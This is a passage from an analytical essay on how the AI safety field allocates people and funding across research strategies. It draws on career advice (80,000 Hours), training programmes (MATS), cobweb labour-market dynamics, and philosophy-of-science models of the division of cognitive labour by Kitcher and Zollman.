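But a funder can shield an organisation from pressure to change direction only while the funder still believes in the work. According to the dataset's author, donors lost confidence in agent foundations once research on large language models became dominant. MIRI itself blamed a lack of progress, and the donors may well have been right to leave. If they were wrong, the few remaining researchers would need another source of money. The new government bodies mostly fund other work, and the research would give venture investors no product to sell.

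## How career advice and training programmes amplify a shift

A field can change direction while every established organisation keeps its strategy, because newcomers may choose different work from the people already there. Careers advisers influence that choice by suggesting which problems matter, training programmes by accepting or rejecting applicants, mentors by offering projects, and employers by deciding whether those projects count as experience. If they all respond to the same news, a small change in advice can become a large change in who gets hired. The change can also stall partway, for example when a programme tries to train people for governance but can't find mentors.

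### 80,000 Hours' bet on AGI

80,000 Hours had already ranked AI as the most pressing problem for nine years when it decided in 2025 to concentrate on AGI. The decision changed how much of its effort went to AI. In the original announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) called AGI by 2030 plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Few people were working on the risks. 80,000 Hours also thought there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed, and that it could help more people use that time.

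The change affected some of 80,000 Hours' programmes more than others. Its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, whereas its podcast had covered many subjects. The job board would be more selective about jobs unrelated to AI but would keep listing them, because a listing takes little time away from other work. Researching and writing a new article takes much more, so 80,000 Hours would do little or no research into careers in other areas. Staff would judge borderline work by how much it helped AI go well rather than how closely it was related to AI, so some work on pandemics could still qualify.

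80,000 Hours planned to look for gaps in AI work and connect people with jobs that would fill them. This plan did not favour governance over technical research, so its effect on the balance between the two depends on which gaps 80,000 Hours identifies. If several training programmes identify the same gap, many people may set out to fill it at once.

80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and that the areas it was leaving would become more neglected. It suggested that others could start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. One reader replied that newer projects could not quickly replace a well-known name and thirteen years of trust. The reader would have preferred a separate organisation for AGI, with a lean version of the old service continuing alongside it. They also argued that if AGI really was five years away, specialists in nuclear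 risk and pandemics needed to be doing their best work now, whether or not they accepted the forecast.

80,000 Hours answered that it had considered creating a separate website and might still do so, but first had to decide how to use its existing staff and website. It had announced the change publicly partly so that others could adjust their plans. This is a reasonable answer for one organisation trying to do the most good with its own resources, but the field then depends on somebody else noticing the gap, raising money and building an audience.

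### A high threshold for turning back

In the announcement, 80,000 Hours also set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach again. It planned to identify in advance signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the likely course of AI or about the organisation's own impact.

The invented payoffs used earlier were a gain of 3 units from switching if timelines are short and a loss of 1 if they are long. If each change of strategy also subtracts half a unit, an organisation should switch once the probability of short timelines rises above 37.5%, but switch back only if it falls below 12.5%. Between those figures, it should keep its current strategy. If each change subtracts a full unit, it should never switch back.

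Through January 2026, the page describing 80,000 Hours' strategy referred to AGI "by 2030". The organisation has since changed this to "within the next decade". It explains in a footnote that it now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, although it gives neither period a probability above one half. It kept the same strategy despite the later forecast. If it had reversed the strategy, it would have done so just as opinion was swinging back towards shorter timelines.

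Steady advice is useful to someone who needs two years to retrain. But if the advice was wrong from the start, the adviser will take longer to correct it, and more people will have acted on it by then.

### What newcomers do to the balance

Suppose a field has 1,100 people, 45% of them in governance, which is close to the staff counts for 2025. It grows by 25% a year, and nobody leaves or changes jobs. After three years it has about 2,148 people, of whom 1,048 are new. If 80% of the newcomers choose governance, governance grows from 495 people to about 1,334, or 62% of the field. Without growth, 188 of the 605 technical staff would have to move to governance to reach the same share.

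More generally, if governance starts with a share *s* of the field and receives a share *e* of newcomers, and the field grows at a rate *g*, its share after *t* years is

*e* + (*s* − *e*) / (1 + *g*)^*t*.

The original staff matter less each year because they are a shrinking share of the field. The table shows the governance share after three years, starting from 45%.

| Newcomers choosing governance | Field grows 10% a year | 25% a year | 50% a year |
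|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 33% | 27% |
| 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 60% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| 80% | 54% | 62% | 70% |

Departures speed up the change. If a tenth of the staff on each side left every year, and the field hired enough people to replace them and still grow by 25%, the 62% would rise to 67%.

This kind of shift does less harm than one in which people abandon existing work. Technical staff would still increase from 605 to about 815, no team would have to close, and the effective number of strategies would fall only from 1.98 to 1.89. But the shift would be slow to reverse. If, after three years, newcomers went back to choosing governance 45% of the time, governance would still have 54% of staff three years later.

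The 80% figure is a high assumption. In McAleese's counts, organisations founded since 2023 had about 45% of their staff in non-technical work, roughly the same as the whole field.

### MATS and its chain of trust

The training programme MATS shows how a few people's judgements can affect many careers. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 prospective mentors applied, and together they wanted 223 scholars, as MATS then called its trainees. MATS expected to have room for 80 scholars. It calls its selection process a "chain of trust". Its staff choose advisers, the advisers help choose mentors, the mentors choose scholars, and the scholars often choose their own projects.

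Twelve advisers rated the mentors who applied to MATS that winter. They came from research nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy institutes and grantmakers, and most applications had ratings from at least three of them. If the advisers had lost confidence in a line of research, it could have lost most of its places in the next cohort, even if no scholar had changed their mind. MATS kept the advisers' names secret at first because it wanted honest ratings, but published some of them after readers objected that nobody outside could judge the process.

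The same process can protect variety. MATS generally accepted mentors with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, but it also took some with ratings between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse. It did this partly to correct for any biases among its advisers. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to advisers who specialised in them.

In winter 2023–24, interpretability was the subject of 52% of MATS scholars' presentations and, by another measure, 44% of their research. MATS planned to cut that 44% to 35% in summer 2024, and to raise the share for oversight and control (safeguards that should work even if a model has harmful aims) from 17% to 27%. It planned this even though interpretability was still the most popular subject among both applicants and prospective mentors. In winter 2025, MATS again "deliberately rebalanced" its research away from interpretability and towards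 evaluations, oversight and control.

By summer 2026, interpretability was no longer the largest group. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) sorts 34 mentoring streams for experimental research by type. Thirteen worked on control and oversight, eleven on tests for dangerous capabilities and eight on interpretability; one stream is counted in two of these groups. The count understates how many people were studying interpretability because it leaves out Neel Nanda's stream, which had ten scholars in winter 2023–24.

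The 2024 plan would have raised the effective number of research areas at MATS from about 3.3 to 3.7, if the remaining 21% of research counts as a single area in both years. It is less certain whether the later changes protected the whole field. Control had been gaining support among senior technical researchers, and several experts McLean interviewed had made safety tests central to their plans. If every training programme had moved from interpretability into control and testing at once, the programmes would have been concentrated in those two areas instead.

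### A shortage of governance mentors

In 2024, a reader who worked in AI policy argued that MATS was moving towards governance too slowly. MATS scholars were most interested in working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which MATS had attributed partly to their research interests. The reader replied that MATS had selected for those interests when it chose its mentors and scholars. ERA, another fellowship, was giving two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance, and the reader wanted MATS to move closer to that share.

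MATS answered that it had been trying to find governance mentors since the winter of 2022–23. In summer 2023 it approached seven people, and only one was interested. It then contacted 25 more for the 2024 programmes, of whom seven were interested, and it had four governance mentors for summer 2024. Other fellowships were already using much of the available talent, and some governance researchers may not have wanted to be associated with a programme known for technical alignment. MATS said it was considering a larger change but was limited by the supply of mentors.

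A shortage of mentors weakens the effect of new advice. A careers website can recommend governance to thousands of readers in a day, but governance researchers need several years to gain enough experience to supervise beginners. Most of a field's current mentors were hired under its previous priorities.

The summer 2026 MATS cohort still leaned heavily towards experimental research. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, and of those who received offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track, 17 policy and strategy, and 20 technical governance. At most 37 of the 126 (29%) had therefore chosen either governance track, and some of them presumably joined technical streams.

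MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027: empirical research, theory, systems security, policy and governance, strategy and forecasting, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. The last two first appeared in autumn 2026, when MATS also moved to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026). The empirical track lists about three times as many mentors and teams as policy and governance, though some appear under more than one track. The new tracks broaden the programme at a time when EA Funds and 80,000 Hours have narrowed, although the biosecurity track also focuses on risks in a world that AI is changing.

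### Where MATS alumni go

MATS had trained 446 fellows by its summer 2026 application round. It reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have helped to found AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research. A programme whose alumni start organisations can influence a field for longer than one that only fills vacancies, because founders choose their own staff and projects.

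Getting a job after training can be difficult, even for MATS alumni. Among scholars who stayed for an extension in spring 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. MATS reports that 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 17% had not found a job by December 2024. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and had done so.

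MATS (2026) also analysed a voluntary 2025 survey answered by 123 alumni. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Mentors therefore influence what trainees study and also help some of them get hired. The survey probably over-represents successful alumni, and its employer categories overlap. In several cohorts, most respondents are counted under both AI safety organisations and leading AI companies, so the survey does not show how many went into governance.

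### Training that lags behind what employers need

Chris Clay argues in *AI Safety’s Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (2025) that if training places change slowly, programmes may keep producing researchers long after employers need other people more. Clay had completed a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, then spent six months applying to others without success. He cites a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, the movement from which 80,000 Hours and many AI safety groups grew. They considered leadership, policy expertise and media engagement the most valuable skills to recruit. Yet Clay counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships and knew of only three for people who did not want to be researchers, each of which accepted at most 2% of applicants.

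In Clay's account, the imbalance reinforces itself. Someone who would be better than 99% of people at government work or advocacy may still fail to get a research fellowship if they are better than only 94% at research. People who get a fellowship are more likely to stay in the field. When they later apply for jobs in management or policy, employers treat the fellowship as a sign of commitment. An experienced manager from a technology company has no equivalent, so former researchers fill many of these jobs too. Young people see this and conclude that they should start with research.

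One experienced hiring manager disagreed. They would usually prefer a researcher to an outside manager, because they could teach a researcher to manage people but could not teach a manager enough about AI to set research priorities. A former civil servant who taught university mathematics agreed. They had once taught technical skills to non-technical people, all of whom dropped out. The hiring manager also thought a lot of effort was already going into training for government and policy.

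On this view, employers prefer former researchers for good reasons, and the imbalance is partly deliberate. The argument is stronger for jobs that involve managing research teams than for jobs that involve persuading legislators, where knowing how a committee works may matter more than being able to train a model.

Clay compares research with other kinds of work and doesn't separate technical safety from governance, so a lawyer who studies AI regulation on a fellowship counts as a researcher. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of sources collected that April, gives separate figures for technical safety and governance. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. It also identifies 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and gives a guess that several hundred people complete them each year. If that means about 500, and everyone found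 work in the area they trained for, governance would receive about a fifth of newcomers. If the field also grew by 25% a year, governance's share of it would fall from 45% to about 33% in three years.

Training programmes may therefore be pushing the field in the opposite direction from the 80% example. The estimate is very rough, partly because, according to the review, "research" in its sources may sometimes include legal and policy research. People also switch areas after training. For example, MATS alumni Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett moved into technical governance at MIRI. Many government officials have never taken a fellowship, and changes in career advice may reach them through universities or not at all.

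### Overshooting after a shortage

Slow training can also make a field overshoot. Economists describe this with the cobweb model, which Richard Freeman applied to engineers in the United States in the 1970s. When engineers are scarce, their starting salaries rise and more students choose engineering. Those students graduate about four years later, and the larger supply pushes starting salaries down. Fewer students then choose engineering, which leads to another shortage.

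Suppose AI governance has 200 vacancies a year and training takes a year. In the first year only 100 people are ready, so 100 posts stay empty. Advisers report a shortage, and for every ten empty posts, eight more people than the usual 200 start training. The next year 280 people compete for 200 jobs. News of the surplus discourages newcomers at the same rate, so only 136 are ready the year after, followed by 251. The swings get smaller and the numbers settle near 200. If twelve extra people responded to every ten empty posts, the sequence would be 100, 320, 56 and 373, and the swings would keep growing.

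The model assumes that newcomers act as if present conditions will last. A student who knows that thousands of others have read the same advice may expect a surplus by the time they finish, and choose something else. The model also assumes a long delay before newcomers can start work, and skills that are hard to use elsewhere. A MATS cohort lasts ten or twelve weeks, and a programming course is useful in many jobs, so shortages of junior technical staff should cause smaller swings than Freeman found among engineers.

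Experienced staff take much longer to train. *Talent Constraints* finds that the field has a strong supply of junior researchers but too few senior ones who can supervise them. Employers therefore look for people who can work without much supervision. Growth of 25% would add 275 jobs to a field of 1,100, while at least 2,000 people are due to finish research fellowships in 2026. Even if McAleese's counts missed half the field, there would be several fellows for every new job, although some will return to degrees or work elsewhere.

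If programmes responded to this surplus by sharply cutting junior places, the field could have too few people ready to become mentors several years later. That would be a cobweb cycle with a delay longer than the fellowship itself. However, *Talent Constraints* reports that recent progress in AI is already shifting demand towards senior staff, so some of today's surplus may be permanent.

Out-of-date information lengthens the delay. *Talent Constraints* reports that the most comprehensive public account of what governance employers want dates from 2023. Someone who used it to choose a two-year course in 2026 would start work in 2028, in response to a shortage that employers described five years earlier. Advisers could reduce the risk of overshooting by publishing how many people are already training for each kind of work, alongside current vacancies.

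## When spreading effort beats concentrating it

An adviser who knows how many people are training for each kind of work still has to judge how many the field needs. The usual argument for keeping several strategies going compares the field to an investor with a portfolio. It has three premises: nobody knows for certain which strategy is right, an extra person adds less to a strategy with many people than to one with few, and the strategies fail for different reasons, so work on one insures against the failure of another.

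The argument for spreading effort needs all three conditions. If the field knew which strategy was right, everyone should work on it. If each extra person added as much to a strategy as the last, everyone should join the most promising one. If the strategies always failed together, a second would offer no protection when the first failed.

### How many people should stay behind

Suppose a new strategy is right with probability *p*, and otherwise the old one is. Effort on the wrong strategy is worth nothing. Effort on the right one is worth the square root of its share of the field, so a quarter of the field achieves half as much as the whole field would. If a share *x* moves to the new strategy, the expected value is

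*p*√*x* + (1 − *p*)√(1 − *x*).

At the best share, moving one more person in either direction makes no difference, which means that

*p*/√*x* = (1 − *p*)/√(1 − *x*).

Squaring both sides and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

At *p* = 0.7, the best share of people to move is 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. This gives an expected value of 0.76, compared with 0.70 if everyone moves. In a field of 1,100 people, about 170 should stay with a strategy that is probably wrong.

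That number falls quickly as confidence rises. At *p* = 0.8 about 65 people should stay, and at *p* = 0.9 only 13 should, which would raise the expected value by less than 1%. The argument therefore matters most when the evidence is fairly balanced. An even split is worth 0.71 whatever *p* is, so it beats moving everyone unless the new strategy is more than 71% likely to be right.

The result depends on the square-root assumption. The table compares that assumption with two others, again at *p* = 0.7. In the linear case, half the effort achieves half as much. With increasing returns, value is the square of the share, so half the effort achieves a quarter as much.

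| Share that moves | Diminishing returns (square root) | Linear returns | Increasing returns (square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 84% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With linear or increasing returns, everyone should move. With mildly diminishing returns, almost everyone should. For example, if value is the share raised to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5, the best share to move at *p* = 0.7 is 98.6%.

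All these numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody has measured how returns diminish in AI safety. The square root also makes the first few people on any strategy unrealistically valuable, so the formula always assigns some people to each strategy, however unlikely it is to work. The example covers only one decision and leaves out what a field might learn by keeping both strategies going.

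### Kitcher's chemists

If every organisation joins the strategy that is more likely to be right, the field will never reach a split of 84 to 16. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrated the problem with the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. He imagined that in 1787 an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier cut the support for this theory from 51% to 49%, and that every rational chemist soon switched to Lavoisier's new chemistry. Each had followed the evidence, but Kitcher called such a community badly run because everyone had switched in response to a very small change.

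In reality a few chemists, including Joseph Priestley, went on defending phlogiston for years. Kitcher thought this was good for chemistry even if it was unreasonable of Priestley. He also welcomed the persistence of Alexander du Toit, one of the few geologists who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent. Both theories looked unpromising at the time, though du Toit's turned out to be broadly right and Priestley's wrong.

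Kitcher's model concerns chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can choose between two methods. If *n* chemists use a method, it succeeds with probability

*p*ᵢ(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p*ᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and *k* sets how quickly extra people stop helping. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed. The best number for the better method, out of *N* chemists, is then

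*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, the methods have limits of 60% and 30%, and *k* is 0.1, so each extra chemist adds about a tenth less than the one before. If all 100 use the better method, they have a 60% chance of finding the structure. If 53 use it and 47 use the other, the chance is 89%. But if there were only seven chemists, all seven should use the better method, because even the seventh would add more to it than to the other. A field that was right to concentrate its effort when it was small can therefore need to spread that effort out as it grows.

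Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. If each method needs less than half the workforce to reach its full potential, the community can give both enough people. If a method needs the whole workforce or more, everyone should use the better one. In between, the best allocation depends on how much the methods' prospects differ.

### Credit for being first

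If every chemist wants to use the method most likely to work, they will all choose the better one. Kitcher suggested that ambition could produce a better division of labour. Suppose there is a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all 100 chemists use the better method, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize, but the first to switch to the other method would have a 2.9% chance. Chemists therefore keep switching until about 68 remain on the better method. The community's chance of finding the structure is then 88.7%, almost as good as the 89.4% from the best split.

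This can fail when methods need a critical mass. In Kitcher's version of that case, each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential. A chemist who switched methods alone would have only about a 0.1% chance of the prize, so nobody switches. If eight switched together, each would have a 0.66% chance, slightly better than staying. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors who can take their staff with them might solve the problem. Here, a group that switches together makes the field more diverse, because its members would not have switched one at a time.

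*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) extends Kitcher's idea to explain why scientists give almost all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Once one team has found a vaccine, a second team that finds the same one adds little. Credit for being first still draws some scientists into less crowded programmes, where they have fewer rivals. But because repeating a discovery earns almost no credit, fewer scientists join unpromising programmes than would if every programme were rewarded for its expected usefulness.

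Others doubt that credit works so well. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) points out that in these models everyone knows what everyone else is working on. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) objects that the first team may get the credit for a result that is wrong. When scientists at the company Amgen repeated 53 landmark cancer studies, they could reproduce only 11% of them, yet other researchers had cited the rest about as often as those that held up. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) argues that well-connected scientists can collect credit for discoveries that others also made, which can keep labour from being divided in the best way. Strevens himself, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examined how the priority rule can leave far too many people in one programme.

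This incentive is probably even weaker in AI safety, because nobody can easily claim credit for a catastrophe that did not happen. In the earlier example of two directors with shared evidence, a director also gained less reputation from being right alone than from being right along with the other. Kitcher's prize does the opposite, rewarding people for being right where few others are.

But many people in AI safety care more about the outcome than the credit. Kitcher calls scientists "altruistically rational" if they will work on a theory they consider inferior because the community needs someone to do it. Such people would volunteer without a prize, but they need to know how many others already have.

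### Diversification or the best bet?

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) was an early argument for having AI safety teams work from different assumptions, so that at least some of the assumptions would be right. For example, researchers who assume that future AI systems will resemble present ones tend to run experiments on current systems, while those who doubt this have more reason to work on theory. Krakovna considered MIRI's research worthwhile, although controversial, because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. She also suggested that funders could filter proposals for quality and then choose by lottery among those that passed.

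Her criterion helps identify neglected work but does not determine how much of it to fund. A small chance that the work is right may justify funding two researchers but not twenty.

In 2022 people in AI safety argued over whether the field should diversify. Supporters pointed to its early concentration on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A few of the first researchers had thought this was the most promising area, but this focus left few people studying other kinds of deep learning, which later looked at least as important. Supporters also drew a comparison with finance, where investors avoid putting everything into the asset with the highest expected return.

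Critics replied that this comparison was mistaken. An investor accepts a lower expected return in exchange for less risk, but AI safety should minimise the probability of catastrophe, so a steadier result has no value of its own. On this view, the choice of topic should depend on how much each extra person adds and what that person is good at. Research on a new topic may have increasing returns at first, because working alone is hard, and AI safety is so small relative to the rest of machine learning that many of its topics might still be at that stage. If a safety technique prevents catastrophe only once it is fully mature, and maturing it takes most of the field, everyone should work on the technique most likely to succeed.

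The critics were right about finance, but the portfolio argument doesn't depend on it. In the square-root example, dividing the field raises the expected value from 0.70 to 0.76, so even someone who is indifferent to risk should prefer to divide it. The disagreement is about whether returns are diminishing yet. The critics' example of a technique that matures only if most of the field works on it is a case of Kitcher's critical mass. It is a good reason to concentrate only if the field has too few people to complete two strategies.

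Their point about individual skills also holds here. Suppose 95% of the field has moved to the new strategy in the square-root example, which is too many. An average person would add 1.9 times as much by going back to the old one, but someone who is three times as productive on the new strategy should stay. The people who go back should be those who lose least by it, and an organisation that moved specialists into unfamiliar work just to balance the field could easily do harm.

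More recent calls for "uncorrelated bets" are based on the rapid growth in funding for AI safety. The argument is that when money is plentiful, funders are more likely to err by overlooking a good approach than by paying for a bad one, so they should support projects with unfamiliar methods and worldviews, such as citizens' assemblies. Growth does strengthen the case for spreading effort, as it did for Kitcher's chemists, provided the new money brings new people, including the mentors and managers that money alone won't produce.

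The square-root example supports only small bets of this kind. With more than two strategies, each one's best share of effort is proportional to the square of its probability of being right. Suppose a leading strategy has a 50% chance of being right and ten unusual ones have 5% each. The ten together are as likely as the leader to include the right one, but the leader should get 91% of the effort and each of the others less than 1%, or about ten people in a field of 1,100. That is enough for a small team on each, if ten people can make progress.

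### When researchers converge

Researchers may also end up on the same problem because they have found the real bottleneck. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said in a podcast interview that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano were all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where people's concepts come from, although they had started from very different directions. He thinks people need several attempts at solving alignment to see the main obstacles, and that their views become more similar the longer they work on it. If he is right, a funder who paid some of them to work on something else for the sake of variety would waste what they had learned.

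If the three worked independently, their agreement is strong evidence, because they could have settled on many other problems. It is much weaker evidence if they took the idea from each other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes the extreme case, in which one persuasive "guru" trained all the experts, so another expert's agreement may add no evidence. Wentworth's three came from different starting points, which makes their agreement more informative, but they also belonged to a small field and could read each other's work. Observers may also miss researchers who didn't converge, because someone who concluded that the bottleneck lay elsewhere might have lost funding or left the field.

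Even strong evidence from convergence does not justify moving everyone to one strategy if returns diminish. Kitcher's chemists all agreed, correctly, that one method was more promising, but they still did better by dividing their effort between methods. If one strategy is 85% likely to be right, the square-root formula leaves about 3% of effort for others. Agreeing on a bottleneck also need not mean sharing a strategy, because researchers can try different methods of solving it.

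### Different labels and shared assumptions

All of this depends on strategies failing for different reasons, which a count of labels does not show. Suppose the field abandons the old strategy and divides itself evenly between two versions of the new one, perhaps one technical and one political. Both depend on the same assumption, which has a 70% chance of being true. Counted by label, the effective number of strategies is 2. But if the two versions complement each other perfectly, the expected value is only 0.70, the same as if everyone had joined one of them, because both achieve nothing if the assumption is false. The split of 84 to 16 between strategies with opposite assumptions has a lower effective number, 1.36, but a higher expected value, 0.76.

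Dividing people between two versions can still make sense if each is getting crowded, but it doesn't protect the field if the assumption is false.

Labels can also hide real diversity. Krakovna noted that views about future AI often varied a good deal within a single research group, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. Two people there might have had the same job title but worked from incompatible assumptions.

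A funder can test whether two strategies are different by looking for a realistic situation in which one fails and the other still works. If future AI is very unlike today's, experiments on current models may be useless while some theoretical work is still useful. If it is similar, the experiments are likely to be worth more. By contrast, if current models were a poor guide to later ones, two laboratories testing different current models for different dangers would both find their work less useful. Strategies that pass this test for one risk may still share another. For example, theory and experiments may both come too late if AGI arrives in two years.

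## How keeping rival approaches alive helps a community learn

The square-root example treated the division of effort as a single decision, but organisations choose repeatedly, and what they can learn depends on their earlier choices. A field that gives up an approach also stops running the experiments that might show this was a mistake. A community has *transient diversity* when it keeps several approaches in use long enough to test them before settling on one.

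### Why mistaken rejections last

Suppose an established method works half the time. A new one works 60% of the time, but researchers know only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%, and they think the two are equally likely. They try it ten times and will drop it if fewer than half of the attempts succeed. They have a 17% chance of dropping it, even though it is the better method. If they drop it, they collect no more results from it, so nothing corrects the mistake.

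The opposite mistake is easier to correct. If the new method works only 40% of the time, there is also a 17% chance that more than half of the ten attempts succeed. But then researchers keep using the method and see more failures, until they change their minds.

When MIRI closed its technical programme in 2024, the field lost most of its agent foundations researchers, and with them much of its ability to find out whether that approach could work. If MIRI was too pessimistic about the approach, the few researchers left will take much longer to show that.

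Sharing results can make a mistaken rejection more likely to spread to every group. Suppose ten groups each try the new method ten times. If they pool their results, all ten drop the method whenever fewer than 50 of the 100 attempts succeed. If each group goes by its own results, a few will be unlucky and drop it, but it is very unlikely that all ten will.

| True success rate of the new method | All ten drop it, results pooled | All ten drop it, each judging alone |
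|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | under 0.0001% |
| 51% | 38% | 0.003% |

When groups judge alone, between one and two out of ten will wrongly drop the method if its true rate is 60%, compared with an average of about 0.2 when they pool their results. But the others carry on, and the groups that gave up can be won back by their later results.

Here the whole community may settle on the worse method even though everyone can see all the evidence and reasons correctly from it. This differs from an informational cascade, in which people go wrong because they see each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them.

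### Zollman's model

Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, studied this problem with simulated researchers who choose between two methods of unknown success rate. Each researcher's belief about a method is a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. These work like a tally of imagined past successes and failures. The researcher expects the method to succeed at a rate of α/(α + β), and after *s* successes in *n* attempts the expectation becomes

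(α + *s*) / (α + β + *n*).

Larger starting values of α and β make a researcher more stubborn. Someone who starts with both at 4 expects a 50% success rate, and raises this to 60% after seeing eight successes in twelve attempts. Someone who starts with both at 44 also expects 50%, but moves only to 52% on the same evidence.

In the basic version, Zollman drew the starting numbers at random between 0 and 4. In each round, every researcher makes 1,000 attempts with whichever method they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. The true success rates are 50% and 49.9%. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everyone had settled on the better method.

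Nobody in the model tries a method they think is inferior just to learn about it. Zollman considered this realistic, because scientists earn tenure and grants for present successes and each would rather leave the exploring to somebody else. As a result, a community can miss the better method even when none of its data are misleading. A researcher who expects one method to work 25% of the time and the other 75% will use the second. If the second does work 75% of the time but the first works 80% of the time, the researcher will never discover that the first is better.

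Zollman compared three networks. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. In a wheel, one researcher at the centre also exchanges results with everybody. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The cycle most often reached the right answer, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. When Zollman tried every possible network of up to six people, denser networks again did worse on average. They also reached agreement faster, which hurt them because one unlucky batch of results could persuade everybody at once to stop testing the better method.

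Stubbornness can keep rival methods alive in a community, as isolation does. Zollman raised the upper limit on the starting numbers from 4 into the thousands, using networks of seven people. At a limit of about 3,000, the three networks did almost equally well. At higher limits the complete network did best, because its members were too stubborn to give up a method after one bad batch and shared enough data to change their minds eventually.

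The cycle performed worse as its members became more stubborn. They saw too few results to overcome their starting beliefs, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as a failure. Isolation or stubbornness alone can keep a good approach going long enough for a fair test, but together they can make the disagreement permanent. An AI safety field divided into confident camps that seldom read each other's work would be both isolated and stubborn.

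### What happened to the bacterial theory of ulcers

Zollman's historical example is the long neglect of the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Two bacteriologists proposed it in 1875, and for decades it competed with the theory that excess acid was to blame. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, published a study of stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people in which he found no bacteria, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. In Zollman's account, so many people read and believed the study that the field abandoned the bacterial theory for more than 20 years. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach in 1979. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of them,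 fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics, and the two won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked whether Palmer's study had caused the field to give up the bacterial theory of ulcers. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before the study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those in any detail, whereas 145 mentioned acid. So the field had largely given up the bacterial theory before Palmer published.

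There were several reasons for this. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their results. From 1943 surgeons could treat ulcers effectively by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. During the Second World War ulcers became so common among soldiers that many doctors blamed stress. The search covered only papers indexed in one database, and papers in other languages may show a different pattern, but four papers out of 162 is a very small share.

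Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case does not show that too much communication is harmful, and they doubt that a better historical example exists. A widely read study also has more readers who might notice its flaws. Palmer cited a 1940 paper in which two researchers warned that the usual stains could miss these bacteria.

The case still illustrates how abandoning an approach stops the flow of evidence about it. By 1954 hardly anyone was working on the bacterial theory, so few people had a reason to question Palmer's choice of stain or repeat his study with another. If a similar mistake happens in AI safety, the decisive loss may come when researchers leave an approach, before anyone publishes the influential paper that later gets the blame.

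### How often less communication helps

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran an earlier, simpler version of Zollman's model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times each. Zollman had set the two methods' success rates only a tenth of a percentage point apart. With ten researchers and a gap of one percentage point, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points, and with a gap of 2.5 points it disappeared. The advantage also shrank when there were more researchers or when they collected more data in each round.

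With 100 researchers and Zollman's original tiny gap, the complete network found the better method 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100% of the time. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977. If each round lasted a week, those averages would be about five months and 38 years.

Less communication helps a community learn only when the community is small, its data are sparse and the rival methods are nearly equally good. AI safety may well be in that position, since some of its research areas have fewer than ten people. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that limiting communication is an odd remedy, because it withholds data from researchers when data are scarce. They would prefer that researchers share everything but be more stubborn or more willing to explore, or that the field demand more evidence before it rejects a theory.

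They also examined a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the method that looks worse. With eight researchers, the cycle performed better than the complete network when they did this 5% of the time, but worse when they did it 35% of the time. Open communication does less harm in a community that keeps testing unpopular options.

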